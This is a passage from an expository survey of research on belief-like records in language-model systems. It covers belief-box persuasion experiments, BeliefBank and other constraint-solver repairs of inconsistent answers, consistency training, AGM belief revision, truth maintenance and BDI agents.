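Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, tested what happens when a model's prompt contains statements labelled as its beliefs. They call the list a "belief box", after the philosophers' image. Each statement has a strength from 1 to 5, and the prompt also sets the agent's open-mindedness from 1 to 5. They used Llama-3.3, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini, and all the agents in a debate ran on the same model.

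They describe a change of belief with the equation

v′ = v + λa

where *v* is the old strength of the belief, *v*′ is the new one, *a* is the force of an argument (negative if it counts against the belief) and λ is the agent's open-mindedness on a scale from 0 to 1. A belief of strength 5 that meets an argument of force −4 would fall to 3 if λ were 0.5. No program did this calculation during the debates. The prompts asked the model to assign a new strength after reading what the agents had said.

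Many of the debates used Aporia, a set of 46 cases about professional ethics. In one case, the question is whether an insurance professional who sells someone a policy commits misconduct in bad faith. Bilgin and colleagues took the belief they call "aligned" from the winning argument and the "misaligned" belief from the losing one. In this case, the aligned belief is that the sale is not misconduct in bad faith.

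In the first experiment, an agent received one side's argument, then saw the other side's and was asked whether it changed its stance. Agents assigned higher levels of open-mindedness changed more often. But the prompt defined level 5 as "You accept an opposing argument and change your stance", and level 1 as dismissing opposing arguments and keeping the same stance, so an agent that followed its instructions would have produced this result. The agents also took a personality questionnaire that scores open-mindedness from 0 to 100. Phi-4's score rose at every level, from 2.67 to 56.00, whereas Llama-3.3's peaked at 77.00 at level 3 and GPT-4o-mini's at 57.33 at level 4.

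In the second experiment, a persuader argued for the aligned belief over four rounds with a target agent that had the misaligned belief in its box at strength 5. The persuader's box contained the aligned belief at strength 1 or 5, the misaligned belief at strength 1 or 5, or nothing. Bilgin and colleagues measured persuasion by the average strength of the target's belief over the whole debate, so a lower average meant a better persuader.

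With all three models, persuaders did better with an aligned belief at strength 5 than at strength 1. Persuaders who had to argue against the belief in their box did worse when that belief was strong, though this held only for Llama-3.3 and GPT-4o-mini, not Phi-4. Persuaders with an empty box showed no consistent pattern. Here too, the instructions could explain the main results. The prompt instructed every persuader to defend its beliefs. It described strength 5 as passionate advocacy and strength 1 as indifference to whether others agree, so a persuader with a strong misaligned belief was instructed to argue passionately for both sides.

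In the third experiment, one agent, the target, faced up to four agents that all disagreed with it. The target started with the aligned belief or, on 100 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with the correct answer. Its belief strength and open-mindedness were both at level 5. The table gives the percentage of targets that changed their belief.

| Questions and number of opponents | Llama-3.3 | Phi-4 | GPT-4o-mini |
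|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1 opponent | 18.40 | 18.00 | 3.20 |
| MMLU, 3 opponents | 15.00 | 15.40 | 0.60 |
| Aporia, 1 opponent | 15.22 | 35.21 | 0.00 |
| Aporia, 2 opponents | 9.09 | 31.30 | 0.00 |
| Aporia, 3 opponents | 10.86 | 40.87 | 0.00 |
| Aporia, 4 opponents | 8.26 | 46.96 | 0.82 |

Bilgin and colleagues conclude that group size affects how often agents change their beliefs, and that larger groups have more influence. On the ethics cases, Phi-4's results broadly fit the second conclusion. GPT-4o-mini's results barely fit it, since its targets never changed their belief until they faced four opponents, and then only 0.82% of the time. Llama-3.3's targets tended to change their belief less often as the group grew. On MMLU, every model changed its answer less often against three opponents than against one, though the difference for Llama-3.3 was not statistically significant.

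These results also fit simple obedience least well. Level 5 told the targets to accept an opposing argument, and most did not. However, the same prompt told them to defend their beliefs and described them as deeply committed, so they had to disobey one instruction or the other. The models may also have known the correct MMLU answers from their training. To separate the influence of the box from that of training, Bilgin and colleagues would also have needed to test outnumbered agents with wrong answers in their boxes.

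Finally, they tried to predict changes in belief from what the agents said. A simple statistical model used only the words of an agent's statement to estimate how much the strength of its belief had changed, then added that change to the previous strength. Its estimates of the new strength were off by 0.632 of a point on average. That suggests some connection between what the agents said and the strengths they reported. But because the model started from the previous strength, and many agents did not change their beliefs, a guess of "no change" might have done nearly as well.

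The experiments are much better evidence that agents obey prompts than that they hold beliefs. They do show that a few sentences in a prompt can influence an agent throughout a debate, which the record view needs to be true. A better test would put only "Mill Road bridge closed" in the box, with no order to defend it, and ask the agent when a parcel will arrive. If the agent allowed extra time for the detour, and stopped doing so after it read a reliable notice that the bridge had reopened, the entry would be working much more like a belief.

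### Records that the language model does not control

Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, think a language model should help build an agent's knowledge base but never serve as one. They argue that people cannot trust an agent whose knowledge is in a model's weights. When such an agent states a falsehood, nobody can find and correct the mistaken entry, and the model's explanation of its answer may be a rationalisation. They also object to designs that leave the model in charge and use symbols only to filter its output. BeliefBank, which repairs a model's contradictory answers with a constraint solver, would be an example.

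Their own system, OntoAgent, keeps its knowledge in an ontology, a catalogue of kinds of things and events and how they are related. It has about 9,000 concepts, which average 16 properties each. A separate lexicon links about 30,000 English word senses to these concepts. For example, because "bake" is linked to preparing food, the system can work out that "strudel" in "He baked a strudel" probably names something baked, even if the word isn't in its lexicon. This supplies some of the background knowledge that the delivery agent had to get from its language model. But it took three decades to build, and the effort such work requires is the main reason most researchers turned to machine learning instead.

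Nirenburg and colleagues want to use language models to reduce that cost. In their experiment, OntoAgent's language analyser read instructions for replacing a fuse on a ship and found six words and two word senses missing from the lexicon. Claude 4.5 then proposed entries for them. For "holder", in "Insert the fuse into the holder", it compared several existing concepts and chose a container used for holding. The entry passed because the concept existed, a container is a suitable place to insert something, and the added detail contradicted nothing about containers in the ontology. A person reviews any proposal that does contradict the ontology, as "penguins cannot fly" contradicts a general statement about birds.

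This design addresses the worry that a model will ignore or misread the record, as long as a symbolic program does the reasoning once an entry is in place. In the experiment, however, Claude carried out every step of adding an entry, including the checks that would suit a symbolic program. Nirenburg and colleagues say they reconstructed those steps afterward, and they do not claim that their account matches what Claude computed. Their account is therefore open to much the same complaint that they make about language models' explanations. Anyone can still read and correct the finished entry, however Claude arrived at it.

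The checks test whether an entry fits with the rest of the ontology, not whether it is true. They would reject an entry that listed a thunderstorm as part of an electrical panel, because a part of a device has to be a physical object. But they would accept an entry that listed a physical object no real panel has as a part, and the agent would then reason from that falsehood as reliably as from anything else in its record.

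## Repairing a model's contradictory answers with a constraint solver

OntoAgent's knowledge took three decades to write. An engineer could fill a record much faster by storing a language model's answers to thousands of questions, but some of the answers would contradict each other. In an example from *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), a model answered that oxygen is colourless, and then that it is blue. It also answered that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green. These answers don't show what colour the model believed oxygen to be.

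Kassner and colleagues proposed storing the model's answers outside the model and repairing them there with a constraint solver. A constraint solver is a program that searches for the best way to satisfy a list of conditions that may conflict.

### How BeliefBank works

BeliefBank first asks Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021, yes-or-no questions such as "Is a swallow a bird?" Macaw gives each answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. The system stores the sentence, the answer and the confidence.

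It also has a list of rules that the researchers supplied, such as "if something is a dog, it has a tail." Each rule has a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it. The penalty is finite because these rules have exceptions, like a dog that has lost its tail.

The system then treats every stored answer as a condition too, with its confidence as the penalty for reversing it. Finding the cheapest way to mark every sentence true or false is a problem that computer scientists call weighted MaxSAT, short for "maximum satisfiability". The solver minimises

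cost = confidences of the answers it reverses + weights of the rules it leaves broken

Suppose the model answers with confidence 0.9 that a swallow is a bird and with confidence 0.6 that it is a fish. The rule that no bird is a fish has weight 0.8. The solver has four options.

| Option | What it costs | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both answers | The broken rule, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Drop "bird" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
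| Drop "fish" | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Drop both | 0.9 + 0.6 | 1.5 |

Dropping "fish" incurs the smallest penalty, so the record now lists a swallow as a bird and not a fish. Unlike this example, BeliefBank multiplies the confidences by a constant, tuned on separate data, to balance them against the rules. It also writes "no bird is a fish" as two rules, one for birds and one for fish, so keeping both answers would break two rules and incur a penalty of 1.6.

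There are over a million ways to mark twenty sentences true or false, and a good solver finds the one with the lowest total penalty without trying them all. Larger sets also include more related answers, which can help the solver decide which answer to keep. For example, Macaw answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. The solver dropped "vertebrate" because Macaw had also answered that a pine is a tree, so dropping "plant" would have broken further rules.

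BeliefBank can also use its stored beliefs to influence later answers. Before asking Macaw a new question about swallows, it can insert three stored beliefs about swallows, using its rules to choose those that would clash most strongly with a "yes" or a "no". Macaw wrongly answered that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when "Swallows are not fish" came before the question. Kassner and colleagues call this feedback, and they can only speculate about why it helps, since the model is being told facts it has already been asked about. It may direct the model's attention to the relevant facts, or make clear that "swallow" means the bird.

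### What the repairs achieved

Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank on 12,525 sentences about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules from two public databases, ConceptNet and WordNet. They asked the questions in ten batches and ran the solver after each one.

They measured consistency as the percentage of rules whose "then" part the system accepted, out of those whose "if" part it accepted. For accuracy they used F1, which combines the percentage of true sentences that the system accepted with the percentage of accepted sentences that were true, and is high only when both are. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of the sentences it accepted were true. One of the false ones it accepted was "A poodle is a bathroom". Most of the sentences were false, so a model that always answered "no" would have had a high percentage of correct answers but a very poor F1.

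| After all ten batches | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw's own answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Feedback of random beliefs about the same subject | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Feedback of the most relevant beliefs | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and most relevant feedback | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver's gain in F1 is less impressive than it looks, because Kassner and colleagues labelled by hand only the sentences that did not follow from others and used the rules to derive the remaining labels. A solver that enforces the same rules was bound to move many answers towards the answer key. The random feedback result is more informative, because that feedback did not use the rules and still raised F1 by 8.5 points, though it did not improve consistency.

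In another small test, a person corrected the wrong beliefs in the record, about six on average, after the first batch. F1 and consistency each ended two points higher than the corrections alone could explain. This suggests that correcting a belief also improves related beliefs, and presumably an uncorrected error can harm them in the same way.

### Getting the rules from another model

People had to collect BeliefBank's rules, which is not feasible for every subject a chatbot can discuss. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, a system that estimates the rules with a second model. This model is trained to predict whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and ConCoRD passes its predictions to a MaxSAT solver as weighted rules. In one example, a model's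 most likely answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model classifies the two answers as contradictory, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to the next candidate, Kabul.

Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on the BeliefBank data. Macaw alone had a different baseline F1 in their set-up, 83.1, so the scores in the two papers are not comparable. ConCoRD raised F1 to 91.4 and consistency from 83.5 to 92.0. Using the hand-collected rules instead gave slightly higher consistency, 93.4, but an F1 of only 86.2, which was surprising because the answer key came partly from those rules. ConCoRD's gain is also better evidence that repair can improve accuracy, because ConCoRD did not enforce the rules that had helped produce the labels.

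Not every repair was an improvement. With a larger version of Macaw, ConCoRD corrected 723 wrong answers and spoiled 277 right ones.

### Working backwards from a possible answer

BeliefBank and ConCoRD repair a model's answers to a given set of questions. The model's reasons for an answer may involve propositions outside that set, and several other systems get the model to state those propositions.

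Entailer (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) looks for a proof of each candidate answer. In one example, its model gave an uncertain answer to whether a suit of armour conducts electricity, so the system used the model to generate two premises, that a suit of armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. The same model then gave a confidence that each premise was true and that the conclusion followed from them. The proof's score is the product of these confidences. If the premises scored 0.95 and 0.9 and the inference 0.95, the proof would score about 0.81, and Entailer would use it over a direct answer with a confidence of 0.6. Entailer can also look for proofs of the premises, and it stops when further proofs no longer raise the score.

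On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Entailer's proofs led to the right answer 75.2% of the time, the same rate as the model's direct answers. Readers judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of its proofs, compared with 34% of Macaw's explanations. But Entailer has no solver, and Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model may accept contradictory statements and that the system does nothing about them.

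In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) combined Entailer's proofs with BeliefBank's repairs. Their system, REFLEX, builds what they call a belief graph, a network of statements joined by inferences. In one example, the question is what heating ice will do, and the options are to change its chemical make-up, leave a puddle or make it even colder. REFLEX turns each option into a statement. It then uses Entailer's model to generate premises that would imply the statement, and to judge whether each premise is true and whether the inference is valid. It repeats this for the premises, up to five levels deep.

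REFLEX also adds the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the pair should be true. Further rules require at least one of the options to be true and penalise accepting more than one. The graphs average over 350 statements per question.

The model rejected both the statement that heating ice will leave a puddle and its negation. Yet it accepted that heating ice will cause it to melt, that melting will result in a puddle, and that the first statement follows from these two. The repair with the lowest penalty was to reverse the model's rejection of the first statement, which gave the correct option. REFLEX then deletes any inferences that still conflict with the statements and uses the rest of the graph to explain its answer.

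Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of multiple-choice questions, without training it on any of them.

| Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

The rule about negations improved consistency the most. When Kassner and colleagues removed it in a test on development data, consistency fell from 96.1 to 90.4. Removing the ordinary inferences lowered it only to 93.8.

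Maieutic prompting is named after Socrates's way of questioning people until their contradictions emerged. In *Maieutic Prompting*, Jung, Welleck and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 a statement such as "War cannot have a tie" and had it complete both "True, because" and "False, because". They then repeated the procedure with each explanation as a new statement. A branch ended when GPT-3 gave opposite answers to an explanation and its negation, which they took as a sign that its answer was reliable. A MaxSAT solver then labeled each statement, including the original, true or false so that the whole set was as consistent as possible.

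Jung and colleagues knew the explanations were unreliable, but by using the conflicts between them, they got much more accurate answers than by simply asking GPT-3. They tested the method on three sets of true-or-false questions that need common sense or factual knowledge. Accuracy rose from 58.1% to 72.5% on Com2Sense, from 54.1% to 69.5% on CSQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 85.2% on CREAK. A rival method, which took a majority vote over many separate explanations, reached 61.4%, 60.8% and 70.5%.

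### Training the rules into the model

BeliefBank, ConCoRD, REFLEX and maieutic prompting all leave the model as it was and rely on a solver to repair its answers. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, use the rules to change the model's weights instead, so that no solver is needed afterwards. During training they penalise the model by

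L = −log P(the rule holds)

where P comes from the probabilities that the model gives to answering "yes" to the questions involved, treated as independent. In the swallow example, the rule that no bird is a fish fails only if both answers are "yes". It therefore holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the loss is about 0.78, using natural logarithms. If training lowers "fish" to 0.1, the probability rises to 0.91 and the loss falls to about 0.09.

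Lowering the probability of "bird" to 0.1 would satisfy the rule just as well. To prevent this, Calanzone and colleagues join known facts to the rules. With "a swallow is a bird" added, the condition holds only when "bird" is true and "fish" is false. This combination starts with a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and training can raise it only by making the model more confident of "bird" and less confident of "fish".

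Researchers used the rules to train Macaw on facts about seven animals and plants from the BeliefBank data, then tested it on others. F1 rose from 81 to 96 and consistency from 83 to 99, while ConCoRD reached 91 on both. The advantage over ordinary training depended on having few facts to learn from. When both methods used three quarters of the facts in the training set, ordinary training scored 97 for F1 and 98 for consistency, and training with the rules scored 95 and 98.

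In a later paper, *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) combine several kinds of rule in one training run. They report that the resulting models are more consistent with all the chosen rules, and that the improvement carries over to similar facts in unseen data sets.

Nearly all the figures above describe models from 2021 to 2023. The 2024 experiments still used Macaw, which has 770 million parameters, and Kassner and colleagues noted in 2023 that REFLEX had not yet been tried on models such as ChatGPT. A current model is unlikely to accept that a poodle is a bathroom, so a solver would have fewer errors of that kind to repair. These experiments do not measure how much it would help with the errors that remain.

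### Consistent mistakes

A model's answers can be consistent without being true. REFLEX made its model's answers about ten points more consistent but left their accuracy almost unchanged. Calanzone and colleagues found a more extreme case when they gave Macaw ordinary training on a small set of facts, about nine tenths of which were false. It learned to answer "false" to almost everything. Its F1 was 3, but its consistency was still 72, because a model can break an "if this, then that" rule only when it accepts the "if" part, and Macaw rarely did. BeliefBank includes some backward rules, partly to stop the solver from marking everything false. For example, anything with a tail must be a dog, a cat or some other animal with a tail.

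Consistency helps accuracy when the model's errors are scattered and its correct answers support one another. Few of Macaw's other answers supported its wrong answer about the pine, so the solver could remove it at a small penalty. When errors support one another, the solver will preserve them. It also cannot distinguish a confident error from knowledge. If the model had given "a swallow is a fish" a confidence of 0.95, the lowest-penalty option in the example would have been to keep both answers and break the rule, at a penalty of 0.8. With BeliefBank's pair of rules, keeping both would have carried a penalty of 1.6, so the solver would have dropped "a swallow is a bird", at a penalty of 0.9, and kept the false answer.

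Several weak rules can together mislead the solver as much as one strong rule. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, and a strong rule supported that answer. But Macaw had also answered that rats catch mice and have tails, and a number of rules treated these traits as weak evidence that an animal is a cat. Because the solver only adds up weights, the weak rules together outweighed both Macaw's answer and the strong rule, and the solver recorded that a rat is a cat. A person would see that one good reason for thinking a rat is not a cat overrides any number of resemblances.

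The source of the rules matters as much as their weights. In REFLEX, the language model generates its own rules, and some are wrong. It once inferred that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour, from the premises that some people don't mind not moving for an hour and that breathing is a kind of movement. Other errors occur because a rule is missing. When asked which loss a human cannot survive, REFLEX chose a lung rather than the liver because its graph didn't include the fact that people can live with one lung. Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. Missing rules contributed to about 30% of these errors, false beliefs that the solver failed to correct also contributed to about 30%, and bad rules contributed to only about 10%.

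Such systems can also be slow. REFLEX's solver takes less than a thousandth of a second per question, and nearly all the time goes on asking the model to propose and judge statements. Kassner and colleagues estimate that building a graph takes about ten seconds if as many of these calls as possible run at once, and several minutes if they run one after another. Entailer took about six minutes per question. Comparing answers also takes much more computation as a record grows, since 100 answers make 4,950 pairs and 1,000 make nearly half a million. So a system can make the answers that bear on one question consistent, but it cannot check everything a large model would say against everything else. Perhaps it doesn't need to, since people live with contradictions they have never noticed, and some logics allow a contradiction without letting every other conclusion follow from it.

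### Whose beliefs the repaired answers are

Kassner and colleagues say that a model believes a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. By this definition, the model in the example believes both that a swallow is a bird and that it is a fish. The solver corrects the record without changing the model's weights, so the model will still answer that a swallow is a fish if someone questions it without the record. The repaired record therefore doesn't describe what the model believes. Kassner and colleagues agree, since they attribute the beliefs in BeliefBank to the whole system. They also claim that REFLEX's explanations are faithful to how the whole system reached its answer, but make no claim about the reasoning inside the model.

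Whether the whole system believes what is in the repaired record depends on how it uses the record. BeliefBank passes, to a small extent, the test for an entry about the bridge in an agent's memory. After recording that swallows are not fish, it can use that record to answer whether swallows have gills. REFLEX builds a new graph for each question, so it may conclude that heating ice leaves a puddle and then start the next question from a model that still rejects this. Schwitzgebel would expect even a belief* to last longer than one question.

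One might reply that the model's first answer should not count as a belief. A woman whose dentist has moved may think of the old address before she remembers the new one. We say that she believes the dentist is at the new address, and that the old one was a slip. Perhaps "a swallow is a fish" was also a slip, and the solver has revealed what the model believed all along.

The comparison suits REFLEX better than BeliefBank. The woman corrects herself with something she already knew, and REFLEX likewise corrected the answer about the puddle with other answers from the same model. BeliefBank made its corrections with rules supplied by researchers. A rule learned from others can still be a belief, since children are taught that no bird is a fish and believe it. But a child can later question what she was taught, whereas BeliefBank cannot change its rules.

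Even in REFLEX, the repair may not recover an opinion the model already had. The solver chooses the consistent set with the lowest total penalty, and its choice depends on nine settings that the researchers tuned on other questions. With different settings, it might have kept the model's answer about the puddle and deleted the inference. If different settings produce different consistent sets from the same answers, the answers do not determine which set the model believed.

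Calanzone and colleagues' method avoids this difficulty because it changes how the model itself answers. After training, the model should answer that a swallow is not a fish without a record to consult or a solver to correct it. If the model has beliefs, this tendency to answer correctly is a much better candidate for one than a sentence that a solver has corrected in a separate file. But nobody can read the sentence in the model's weights, or delete it if it turns out to be wrong.

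## Revising stored beliefs by rule

An engineer can delete a sentence from a belief store, but other sentences that depended on it may stay behind. If the Mill Road bridge reopens and the delivery agent deletes the sentence saying it is closed, but keeps the conclusion that it is impassable, the agent's vans will go on taking the ring road. Adding a sentence may also introduce a contradiction with something already in the store.

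The best-known rules for making such changes come from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give the AGM theory its name. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where a similar problem arises when a legislature repeals a law that others depend on.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes a theory in which an agent's beliefs form a set of sentences, *K*, which can change in three ways.

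Expansion adds a sentence *p* and removes nothing. The result is K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), where Cn stands for everything that follows logically from the sentences in the brackets. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes *p* and enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply it. An agent might contract when it finds out that its source for *p* was unreliable, even though it has not learned that *p* is false. Revision, K ∗ p, adds *p* and removes whatever contradicts it. The philosopher Isaac Levi built revision out of the other two operations:

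K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ¬p means "not *p*". To accept that the bridge is open, the agent first gives up the belief that it is not open, then adds the new belief.

The AGM postulates are conditions that any rational change should meet. These are the six basic ones for revision.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. |
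| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | It believes the new information. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | It gains only what follows from its old beliefs and the new information. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new information contradicts nothing, it gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | It does not end up with a contradiction unless the new information was one. |
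| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the information makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates together require that revising by "*p* and *q*" have the same result as revising by *p* and then adding *q*, as long as *q* does not contradict the agent's beliefs after the first step. An agent that meets all eight postulates behaves as if a single well-behaved ranking determined which beliefs it gives up, but the postulates do not specify that ranking.

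### Ada in Paris

Suppose an agent's store holds two sentences, "Ada is in Paris" and "whoever is in Paris is in France". Together they imply that Ada is in France. The agent then learns that she is not in France.

Levi's recipe requires the agent to first stop believing that Ada is in France. The agent looks for the largest parts of its store that do not imply that she is there, called remainders. There are two, each containing one of the original sentences, so there are two minimal repairs.

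| The agent gives up | It keeps | It can now conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ada is in Paris | Whoever is in Paris is in France | Ada is not in Paris |
| Whoever is in Paris is in France | Ada is in Paris | Someone can be in Paris without being in France |

Giving up both sentences would also remove the conflict, but the agent would lose more than it had to. In the AGM theory, a selection function picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps whatever they have in common. If the function picks one remainder, the agent keeps one sentence, but if it ranks the two equally and picks both, the agent loses both sentences because the remainders have nothing in common.

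Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their entrenchment, meaning how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. He would generally keep a law of nature over a report of a single fact, because the law explains more. By this standard, the agent should keep the rule about Paris, which applies to millions of people, and conclude that Ada has left the city. Most people would draw the same conclusion.

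An agent should sometimes give up a general rule when it conflicts with other beliefs. If an agent believes that Pip is a bird and that all birds fly, and then learns that Pip cannot fly, it should give up the rule, since Pip may be a penguin. Logic shows that one of the two earlier beliefs must be false, but the agent needs to know something about birds to tell which one.

A third way to resolve Ada's case is to reject the news. If Ada has just sent a photograph of herself at the Eiffel Tower, and a neighbour who is often wrong reports that she is not in France, the agent should keep both of its old beliefs. Doing so violates the postulate of Success, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the most controversial of the six. An alternative called semi-revision adds the new sentence to the store and then restores consistency by removing the least valuable of the conflicting sentences,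 which may be the new one. BeliefBank's solver does something similar when it reverses the answers that carry the lowest penalty.

### Closed sets and finite bases

In the AGM theory, the set of beliefs contains everything that follows from it. An agent that believes Ada is in Paris therefore also believes that Ada is in Paris or the moon is made of cheese, and infinitely many other things. No computer could store such a set, and nobody believes all of it in the ordinary sense. Levi answered that the set contains what a person is *committed* to believing, whether or not she has worked it out.

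The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed an alternative, the belief base, which is a finite set of sentences that the agent holds independently of one another. The agent derives its other beliefs from the base and loses them when the base no longer implies them. A base can therefore accommodate the beliefs that were a problem for Fodor's theory, such as the belief that there are no elephants on Jupiter. The agent doesn't need to store a sentence about this if its stored sentences imply it.

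Two agents with the same beliefs can revise them differently after learning the same thing. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry, and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately. Bob's base contains the first belief and the sentence that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it, which together imply the second. When both learn that the party will not support the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to. If their beliefs are represented as logically closed sets of sentences, Abe's and Bob's sets are identical, so the difference has to come from how each of them selects what to give up.

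Bases also avoid the most disputed AGM postulate for contraction, Recovery:

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

This requires that if an agent gives up *p* and then accepts it again, it regains everything it believed before. Sometimes that is reasonable, since someone who loses and then regains the belief that she has a dollar in her pocket seems to end up where she started. But suppose the agent begins to doubt that Ada is in France, and so also gives up its belief that she is in Paris. Later it learns from her phone bill that she is in France after all, though the bill does not mention a city. Recovery requires the agent to believe again that she is in Paris.

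This happens because a closed set that contains "Ada is in Paris" also contains "if Ada is in France, she is in Paris". Recovery requires the agent to keep this conditional when it gives up the belief about France, and to use it as soon as the phone bill arrives. A base never contained the conditional as a separate belief, so after the contraction it holds only the rule about Paris, and adding "Ada is in France" does not restore the belief that she is in Paris.

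Hansson replaced Recovery with a condition called Relevance, which also prevents needless losses. An agent may give up a belief only if that belief helps, together with others in the base, to imply the one it is removing. In Ada's case, the agent may drop the sentence about her whereabouts or the rule about Paris, but not an unrelated sentence about her nut allergy.

### Doyle's truth maintenance

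A program that stores only a base works out whether the bridge is impassable each time the question comes up, so it has no outdated conclusion to remove when the bridge reopens. This can be slow when a conclusion takes many steps. Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system instead stored the conclusions along with the reasons for them.

In Doyle's system, each sentence is either "in", meaning the system currently believes it, or "out". A sentence is in if at least one of its justifications holds. The justification for "Ada is in France" would consist of "Ada is in Paris" and the rule about Paris. If either goes out, the justification fails and the conclusion goes out too, unless it has another justification. A record of Ada's phone connecting to a French network can serve as a second justification and keep the conclusion in.

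A justification can also require that some sentence be *out*. This lets a system assume things by default. It can believe that a bridge is open as long as it does not believe that the council has closed it. When a closure notice arrives, the assumption goes out, along with every route that relied on it. When the council withdraws the notice, the assumption comes back without anyone adding it again.

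Doyle did not allow sentences to justify one another in a circle. Suppose an agent believed the bridge was closed on the grounds that vans were avoiding it, and believed vans were avoiding it on the grounds that it was closed. The agent would hold both beliefs long after the bridge had reopened. An agent built on a language model runs this risk whenever it treats its own old notes as new evidence.

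When the system finds a contradiction, it traces the justifications back to the assumptions behind them and withdraws one. In Ada's case, it would trace the conflict to the rule and the sentence about Paris, and ignore the nut allergy. It would still need something like Gärdenfors's ranking to choose sensibly between the two. But the agent could explain why it believes that Ada is in France, which it could not do from a plain list of beliefs, and an engineer could check the explanation against the recorded justifications.

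### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman, whose notion of acceptance came up in the discussion of probes, also described people as planners who act on beliefs, desires and intentions. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff later gave these three notions a precise logic, and programmers used them to design software called BDI agents.

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the cycle that a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent repeats. The agent takes in information through its sensors and passes it to a belief revision function, which is supposed to update the beliefs without creating contradictions. The agent then generates desires, which may conflict, from its updated beliefs and current intentions. It filters these desires to get intentions, which must be consistent, and carries out a plan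 for each. For example, a delivery agent might want both to arrive by noon and to save fuel. If it learns that a bridge is closed and finds that it can't do both, it might adopt arriving by noon as an intention and take the ring road. In most BDI systems, a programmer writes the plans beforehand and the agent only chooses among them.

In Jason, a programming language for BDI agents, part of the delivery agent might look like this:

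`closed(mill_road_bridge)[source(council)].`

`impassable(X) :- closed(X).`

`+closed(X) : on_route(X) <- !find_new_route.`

The first line is a belief labelled with its source. The second is a rule that anything closed is impassable. The third is a plan by which the agent adopts the goal of finding a new route when it comes to believe that something on its current route is closed. Jason applies the rule only when the agent needs to know whether something is impassable, so deleting the first line also removes the conclusion.

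Jason's standard belief revision function only adds and deletes the beliefs it is given, so the programmer has to prevent contradictions. Without a rule against it, the agent can believe both that the bridge is open and that it is closed.

The agent consults these beliefs on every cycle, so there is some reason to call them beliefs. But it can use only information in a form that its programmer expected. It cannot read the council's notice or understand a driver who writes that the bridge "has been shut since the flood".

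### Adding a language model

Two systems use language models in different ways to close this gap. NatBDI stores the agent's beliefs and plans in English, so it needs no translation into logic. To decide when a plan applies, it uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but that model may be wrong. ChatBDI leaves a BDI agent's beliefs in their formal language and uses a language model to translate messages between the agent and people. The formal reasoning stays reliable, but it may start from a mistranslated message.

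Agiollo and Omicini worry that most agent builders now skip this structure and let the language model do everything. Following Ricci and colleagues, they call the trend "eliminativism" and argue that it makes large systems harder to engineer. They also note that many of these agents already keep a text description of the world, which would map easily onto a belief base.

*NeuSymMS* (Sultan, Thuraisamy and Rajaratnam, 2026) describes a chatbot memory that divides the work between a language model and a rule engine. After each turn of a conversation, a small language model extracts up to ten facts. Each fact has a subject, a relation, a value and a confidence between 0 and 1. From "I just moved to Toronto", the model might extract (user, lives in, Toronto) with a confidence of 0.95. The rules run in CLIPS, a program NASA originally developed for building expert systems.

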